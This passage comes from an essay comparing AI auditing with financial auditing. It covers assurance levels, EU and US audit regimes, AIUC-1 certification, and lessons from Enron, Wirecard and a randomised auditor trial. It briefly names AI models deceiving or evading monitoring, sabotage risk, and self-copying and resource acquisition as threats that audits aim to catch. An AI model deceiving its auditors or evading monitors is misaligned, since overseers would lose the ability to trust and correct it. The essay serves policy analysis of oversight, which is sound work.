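An AI auditor could come closer to a financial audit by sampling a chatbot's logs for a past month. The sample would come from a complete list and include real attackers, so the auditor's opinion on that month could be about as firm as one on a set of accounts. But most customers want to know about the answers they will get next month. Brundage and colleagues propose certificates that name the model version and safety settings they cover and lapse when these change materially. Someone would still have to decide which changes are material.

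### The opinion

Financial auditors choose among four opinions, each with a defined meaning. AI auditors have no accepted equivalent, and Lam and colleagues warn that readers may not know how to interpret a simple pass or fail. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for a different part of the opinion, the auditor's degree of confidence.

| Level | Work and access | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost and readiness |
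|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months on one system, with some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000; pilots exist |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months; partial access to model internals, staff interviews, repeats of some company tests | Problems outside the sampled areas; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more; forecast for early to mid-2026 |
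| AAL-3, high | Several years of monitoring, with full access to models and relevant staff | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year; perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks by several teams, unannounced inspections, tamper-evident records | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year; perhaps late 2027 |

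The costs are loose estimates, and the dates for the top two levels depended on heavy investment starting soon after January 2026. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risks from its models. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first AAL-1 audits.

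An accountant would probably call AAL-1 a review. Brundage and colleagues concede that it would not count as an audit under some other industries' standards. Financial auditors must seek reasonable assurance against both fraud and error, whereas an auditor at AAL-1 or AAL-2 assumes the company is not actively deceiving anyone. The gap may be smaller in practice because financial auditors have a poor record of catching fraud.

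### Attempts under existing standards

The European Union already requires audits that follow the financial model quite closely. Under its Digital Services Act, online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year. The audit covers their duties under the Act, which include assessing and reducing risks from the algorithms that recommend content. As in a financial audit, the auditor analyses inherent, control and detection risk and seeks reasonable assurance. Unlike New York's law, the EU rules prescribe the possible outcomes, which Lam and colleagues list as "positive", "positive with comments" and "negative".

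Platforms published the first audits in late 2024. Accounting firms did many of them, generally under ISAE 3000, the IAASB's general assurance standard. The standard has rules on evidence and reporting but does not specify how much risk a platform must remove. The Act requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures. Platforms must give auditors the benchmarks they use to monitor their own compliance, so auditors can easily end up judging a company by its own benchmarks.

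North American accountants also want to apply their existing standards, oversight and judgement to AI. In 2025 the AICPA and its Canadian counterpart, CPA Canada, published a paper on how they could do so, *Closing the AI trust gap*. Both bodies represent accountants who would earn fees from this work. Accounting Today's *Accountants well positioned to meet growing demand for AI assurance* reports that firms already offer services such as impact assessments and tests of whether a model meets set performance criteria. Melissa Robertson, who leads CPA Canada's research, was more cautious in its article *Accountants play a critical role in building trust in AI*, where she described many firms as "still exploring" the service.

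SOC 2 is the accountants' standard report on a technology company's controls. A company can include AI systems in a SOC 2 examination, but the criteria in force concern security and similar controls, so a clean report is not evidence that a model's answers are safe or correct. For example, METR's *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025) covers the design of controls over METR's Inspect Action platform on 1 August 2025, not whether METR's evaluations of AI models are sound. The revised criteria, still in draft, should cover emerging technologies such as AI, according to a webcast notice from the accounting firm KPMG.

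In October 2026 the AICPA announced a joint offering with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies and insures AI agents. These are AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence. The offering combines SOC 2 with AIUC's own standard, AIUC-1, according to *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026). The partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents, according to *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026).

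AIUC-1 covers security, safety, reliability, accountability, privacy and effects on society. AIUC first looks for gaps in the client's safeguards and helps fix them, and the whole process usually takes four to eight weeks, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. An accredited audit firm reviews the agent's code, settings and logs, according to Sensiba, one such firm. Schellman, an AIUC partner, says AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate.

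AIUC repeats the tests every quarter and renews the certificate every year. This helps address the problem that a model may be updated after it passes. According to the audit software company Fieldguide, a pass from a year ago "says very little" about today's system. Quarterly tests are a clear improvement on an annual audit, although a developer can still change the model the day after a test.

AIUC-1 is less like a financial audit in other ways. AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, helps clients prepare, and tests and certifies their agents. An accounting firm could not audit financial systems it had helped a listed client design. AIUC-1 also doesn't define "AI agent", so a client has some freedom to choose what to submit.

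KPMG obtained an AIUC-1 certificate in August for aIQ Capture, an agent that interviews the firm's staff to record their expertise (KPMG, 2026). The agent went through more than 900 tests for failures including invented facts and prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack an agent). The tests were not randomly sampled from ordinary use, so nobody could calculate a failure rate from them as in the drug example. KPMG's Aisha Tahirkheli called the certificate "evidence of rigor" but said it does not eliminate risk, according to CFO Dive.

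Pairing AIUC-1 with SOC 2 also means relying on the reputation of SOC reports. Accountants quoted in the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* fear that software vendors are damaging that reputation by promising quick, cheap reports.

### Can rules of conduct come before agreed criteria?

Financial history suggests that auditors can work without accounting standards. Parliament dropped Britain's 1844 audit requirement in 1856 and restored it for companies generally in 1900. The British profession did not begin to issue accounting standards until around 1970, so auditors there worked without them for about seventy years. Most of the ten American auditing standards would also make sense for other kinds of audit. An auditor needs training, independence and enough evidence to audit an AI system, just as they do to audit a company's accounts. Such standards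 could have ruled out the random scores in New York even without a minimum impact ratio.

Settled metrics could take a long time to develop and might be out of date by the time they are ready. Brundage and colleagues warn that rigid methods could lock in immature practices. They see auditing as separate from setting standards, so auditors can start by checking whether developers follow the law and their own published policies. Early audits would also show which criteria are workable.

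But in Britain in the 1960s, accountants could reach very different results for the same company without breaking a rule. In 1967 the electrical manufacturer AEI, which was fighting a takeover by its rival GEC, forecast a profit of £10 million for a year that was almost over. GEC won, and AEI's accounts for that year showed a loss of £4.5 million. Accountants attributed about £5 million of the difference to facts and the remaining £9.5 million to matters of judgement. The embarrassment helped push the British profession into writing accounting standards.

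An AI opinion without agreed criteria has the same weakness, and its readers are less likely to notice. Two auditors could test the same chatbot and follow every rule of conduct, yet one could pass it and the other fail it because they define a prohibited answer differently. A customer who sees the pass will probably assume the product is safe, and the auditor's careful procedures make that mistake more likely. ISAE 3000 guards against this by requiring suitable criteria.

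The objection is persuasive against general opinions on whether a system is safe, but much weaker against rules of conduct. Accountants can already issue an agreed-upon procedures report, which gives no assurance, when an opinion would claim too much. Sensiba's *AI Accuracy* advertises such reports for AI. In the drug example, the auditor could report that it put 300 randomly drawn questions to a named version of the chatbot on stated dates, and that no answer recommended a dose. A hospital could use that finding even if no one had agreed on what makes a chatbot safe.

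## Who should write AI auditing standards and oversee the auditors?

Someone has to write and update the rules for AI auditors, and discipline auditors who break them. In financial auditing, professional bodies and public regulators share this work, and their record is mixed.

### Enron and Wirecard

Enron, a Texas energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after years of clean audit opinions from Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms. Enron had moved debts and losses into partnerships that it left out of its accounts. Accounting practice allowed this only if independent investors put up equity worth at least 3% of a partnership's assets. In a partnership called Chewco, Enron's own cash secretly backed about half of this supposedly independent equity.

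Andersen said Enron had hidden the side agreement. But Andersen admitted an error of judgement over another partnership. It had also taken one of its technical experts, Carl Bass, off Enron matters after he objected to Enron's accounting and Enron complained. In November 2001 Enron cut its reported profits for 1997 to 2000 by $586 million.

Andersen earned $25 million from auditing Enron in 2000 and $27 million from other work for the company. When Andersen's partners met in February 2001 to decide whether to keep Enron as a client, they noted that the fees could reach $100 million a year.

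Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion of its cash probably did not exist. EY, another of the largest firms, had given it clean opinions for about a decade. The Financial Times reported that for three years EY relied on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and a trustee instead of asking a Singapore bank directly about accounts that supposedly held up to €1 billion. American auditors made this kind of check with outsiders routine in 1939, so better standards would not have helped much here. In 2023 Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new listed clients.

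A client's fee puts pressure on an auditor because refusing to sign may lose the client at once, while an undeserved clean opinion hurts the firm only later, if someone exposes it. Suppose a firm expects $30 million in profit from a client over the next decade and would lose all of it by refusing to sign. If signing carries a 5% chance of a scandal that costs the firm $400 million, the expected cost is $20 million, so the firm gains by signing. Inspectors can change this result by making exposure more likely, and a regulator can change it by taking away the client's power to dismiss the auditor.

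Few auditors are this calculating. Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore (2002) argue in *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* that much of the bias is unconscious, and that an auditor with a reason to prefer one answer tends to find the evidence for it more convincing.

### What inspections find

According to the PCAOB, its inspectors found serious deficiencies in 40% of the audits they reviewed in 2022, 46% in 2023 and 39% in 2024. The rate for the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) was lower, and fell from 26% in 2023 to 20% in 2024.

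A deficiency of this kind means the auditor did not have enough appropriate evidence for the opinion when they signed it. The accounts may still have been right, and the auditor may do the missing work later and find no error. Inspectors choose many audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. Still, two decades after Congress created the PCAOB, about two in five of the opinions it checked lacked proper support. Nobody can calculate a comparable rate for AI audits, because no inspector reviews a sample of them.

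Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, thinks auditing has a deeper problem than poor enforcement. In *The Audit Society* (1997), he describes how British governments of the 1980s and 1990s extended auditing to hospitals, schools and universities. Auditors could not judge every lesson or operation, so they checked whether each organisation had systems for controlling its own quality. Organisations responded by producing the records auditors wanted to see. Outsiders felt reassured, but there was little evidence that teaching or medical care had improved. Because outsiders cannot easily observe the quality of an audit, a scandal usually leads to calls for more auditing instead of doubts about whether auditing works.

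Enron fits the last part of this argument well, since Congress responded with more inspections and a new audit of internal controls. But research on those reforms suggests they did some good. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reviewed studies of audits in many industries for lessons about AI. One study found that foreign auditors of US-listed companies did better audits if the PCAOB could inspect them than if it could not. Another found that inspections improved quality by driving weaker auditors out of the market.

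Independence rules have a more mixed record. Auditors who could expect to sell a client other services later tended to do worse audits, which supports the restrictions on consulting. Other rules make the lead partner hand over to a colleague, who looks at the client afresh but knows less about it. This brought few benefits, although companies corrected more past accounts in the two years after a change.

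These findings are good evidence against the claim that financial auditing is only a ritual, but they are less reassuring about AI auditing. Without agreed standards to apply, an inspector of AI audits could easily end up checking only whether the paperwork was complete, which is the outcome Power describes.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor?

Raji and Xu's team also compared 13 American audit schemes, covering everything from organic food to nursing homes. In nine of them, including financial audits, the audited organisation chooses and pays the auditor. In the other four, a regulator chooses and pays the auditor, and public officials carry out the audit. Six of the nine are third-party schemes, all of which require auditors to be accredited or similarly recognised. Only two, for financial statements and for greenhouse gas emissions in California, require auditor rotation.

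Auditors tend to be lenient when their clients choose them. Car owners, for example, are less likely to return to an emissions testing station that fails their car, and stations that can sell them other services are more likely to pass cars that should fail. In a study of nearly 17,000 supplier audits, auditors were more lenient at factories they had inspected before.

The best evidence comes from a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, where many polluting plants must pay for a yearly environmental audit. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied 473 plants for two years. In the control group, 240 plants went on choosing and paying their own auditors. For the other 233, the researchers changed four things:

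- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central pool.
- They sent engineers to repeat a random sample of the auditor's measurements.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (dust and soot). Independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit, which suggests that the auditors made them up. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. Some auditors worked in both groups and were more truthful in the reformed one, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest people. The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, apparently because they expected the regulator to see accurate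 reports.

Raji and colleagues cite this trial as evidence that companies should not pay their own auditors. The trial supports that conclusion, but the researchers changed several things at once, and the repeat measurements may have caused much of the effect. Changing only who pays auditors might achieve less.

The repeat measurements would suit some AI audits better than others. If an auditor reports that a chatbot gave no prohibited answers to 300 questions, a second team can ask the same version the same questions. It would be harder for that team to check a judgement that a developer's safeguards are adequate. Random assignment would also be hard at first, because few organisations are competent to examine the most advanced models.

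Raji, Xu and their colleagues want an oversight board to set standards for AI auditors and discipline them. They also want a regulator or accreditation body to choose the auditor, or a central fund to pay for the audit. Listed companies already pay most of the PCAOB's budget through a compulsory fee, and AI developers could fund their audits in the same way without choosing their auditors.

### Three views of the financial model

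*The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin et al., 2024) argues for a permanent board to write and keep revising auditing standards. It calls one-off standards "actively harmful" because competing documents multiply and soon go out of date. ChatGPT, for instance, gained new underlying models and the ability to handle images in less than a year, so an audit standard written for the first version would have missed much of what the product could do by the end of 2023.

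One proposed model is the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which issues guidance when new accounting questions come up. But FASB writes accounting principles, so it is a better precedent for a body that defines acceptable AI behaviour than for one that tells auditors how to work. The AICPA's Auditing Standards Board, the IAASB and the PCAOB are closer precedents for the latter.

Manheim and colleagues also admire the access that financial auditors get to a client's private records. They would let AI auditors sign confidentiality agreements, provided that the agreements are public. They reject audits that the developer controls, and they dislike developers using audits to find faults and then quietly fixing them. They want an auditor who finds that a model will help with an attack to disclose it in the report, even if the developer retrains the model before release. This goes further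 than financial auditing, where a company can correct an error before publishing its accounts and still get a clean opinion.

The proposed board would offer guidance, and regulators could decide whether to make it binding. This makes the board easier to set up, but nothing in the proposal would stop a careless auditor from ignoring the guidance. The proposal concedes that a board alone would not prevent the industry from capturing the process.

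Farley and Lansang (2025), in the law journal article *AI Auditing*, borrow much more from the financial regime. They want the government to require audits of at least some AI systems, and an oversight body to certify the auditors, review their work for deficiencies and publish the results, as the PCAOB does. An existing agency could do this, or Congress could create a new one. The audits would cover a system's data, the model and how a company uses it.

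They illustrate this with an insurer whose AI system charges too much in certain neighbourhoods. An outsider who sends in test applications can discover the high prices. An auditor with internal access can also trace them to old data from when more young drivers lived there and accidents were more common.

If a system failed its audit, Farley and Lansang would suspend legal claims over it while the company repaired it, an arrangement with no close counterpart in financial auditing. Companies would have less reason to hide problems from their auditors, but people harmed by the system in the meantime would have to wait for compensation or go without it. The plan also lets companies keep paying their own auditors and relies on oversight to counter the pressure this puts on them. The Gujarat trial suggests that changing auditors' incentives directly would be safer.

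Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024), in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, fear that the established accounting firms will take over AI auditing and bring their habits with them. In 2017 the Big Four audited 497 of the companies in the S&P 500. These firms have a long history of helping to write laws that create work for them. William Deloitte and Edwin Waterhouse, whose names survive in today's firms, helped shape an 1868 British law that prescribed a form of railway accounts in which their own firms specialised.

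This could happen again under the EU's Digital Services Act. An auditor who thinks a platform's own benchmarks need work can still give a "positive with comments" conclusion. The auditor's suggestions then shape the next year's benchmarks, so auditors and platforms gradually set the standards together, and others have little say. A sentence added late to the rules makes clear that a platform may use its financial auditor for this audit too. Auditors may also leave out anything they cannot audit if they explain why, and Terzis and colleagues expect them to use this to avoid the hardest questions, such as a platform's effects on society.

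They are no more confident about start-ups, which depend on venture capital and may be just as reluctant to upset clients. Specialist evaluators also have their own priorities. METR, for example, became known for testing whether a model could copy itself and acquire resources, while the company Fiddler offers tests of robustness, fairness and privacy. A developer that can choose its auditor can therefore influence which dangers the auditor looks for.

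These fears have partly come true, since accounting firms did many of the first audits under the Act. Terzis and colleagues would still keep compulsory audits. They recommend publishing the contracts and the names of the people who did the work, and having auditors list the documents that a platform refused to hand over. EU transparency rules for financial audit firms do not cover firms that audit only algorithms. Terzis and colleagues reject the accountants' preference for standard, repeatable methods and for phrases such as "reasonable assurance", which they find too vague to mean much. Their objection to repeatable methods is less convincing for narrow claims, such as a chatbot's failure rate, where others can repeat the test to check the result.

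### Current policy in the United States

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with the White House on the safety of advanced AI. They promise to monitor risks, set up internal controls and bring in outside auditors or evaluators to assess whether the controls work. An independent committee of each company's board is to oversee the findings. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the deal as "police yourselves". The White House is considering whether to make the framework binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

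The accord set no dates, but in December the companies agreed on some with a government task force, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. He supervised the PCAOB when he led the SEC from 2017 to 2020. Each company is to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards for its safety controls by 31 January 2027. An auditor could therefore start work a month before the standards exist, and the company under audit will write them. There is no deadline for finishing the audit.

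Desai (2026) says in *Schellman CEO* that the accord does not define who is qualified to do these assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. One might hire a firm that had helped design its controls, or agree to a scope that left out the main risks. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain customers from the qualifications she proposes. Her criticism is still sound, because accountants have detailed rules on each of these points.

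State laws do not fill the gap. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies most of its duties to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train the largest models. These developers must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, their approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation. But the law does not require developers to hire an auditor, and it sets no qualifications for auditors. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows California's approach and creates a state office to oversee developers.

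California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required yearly independent audits and had a state agency write binding rules for the auditors. An early version of the state's SB 53 would also have required audits, starting in 2030, but legislators removed the requirement. In 2025, lawmakers in Illinois and Michigan introduced bills requiring yearly outside audits. Of these proposals, California's SB 813, also introduced in 2025, came closest to licensing auditors. It would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI systems, and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits.

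The VET AI Act, a bill Senator John Hickenlooper first introduced in 2024, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write voluntary guidelines for AI assurance. A committee would recommend criteria for certifying the people who provide it. This arrangement resembles the early AICPA more than the PCAOB, because experts would write the rules but no inspector would enforce them.

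Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws, though Anthropic said it would rewrite that part. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic has an interest in the rules because evaluators would examine its models.

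The draft may have more serious weaknesses than its lack of a licensing requirement. In the studies that Raji and colleagues reviewed, making the licensing rules for American accountants stricter or looser had no meaningful effect on their quality. Licensing also tends to reduce the supply of practitioners, and AI auditing already has few. Raji and colleagues therefore prefer accreditation by a professional body, combined with public oversight. The evidence for inspecting auditors' work is stronger, so regular checks by a regulator would probably do more than licensing to make evaluators reliable.
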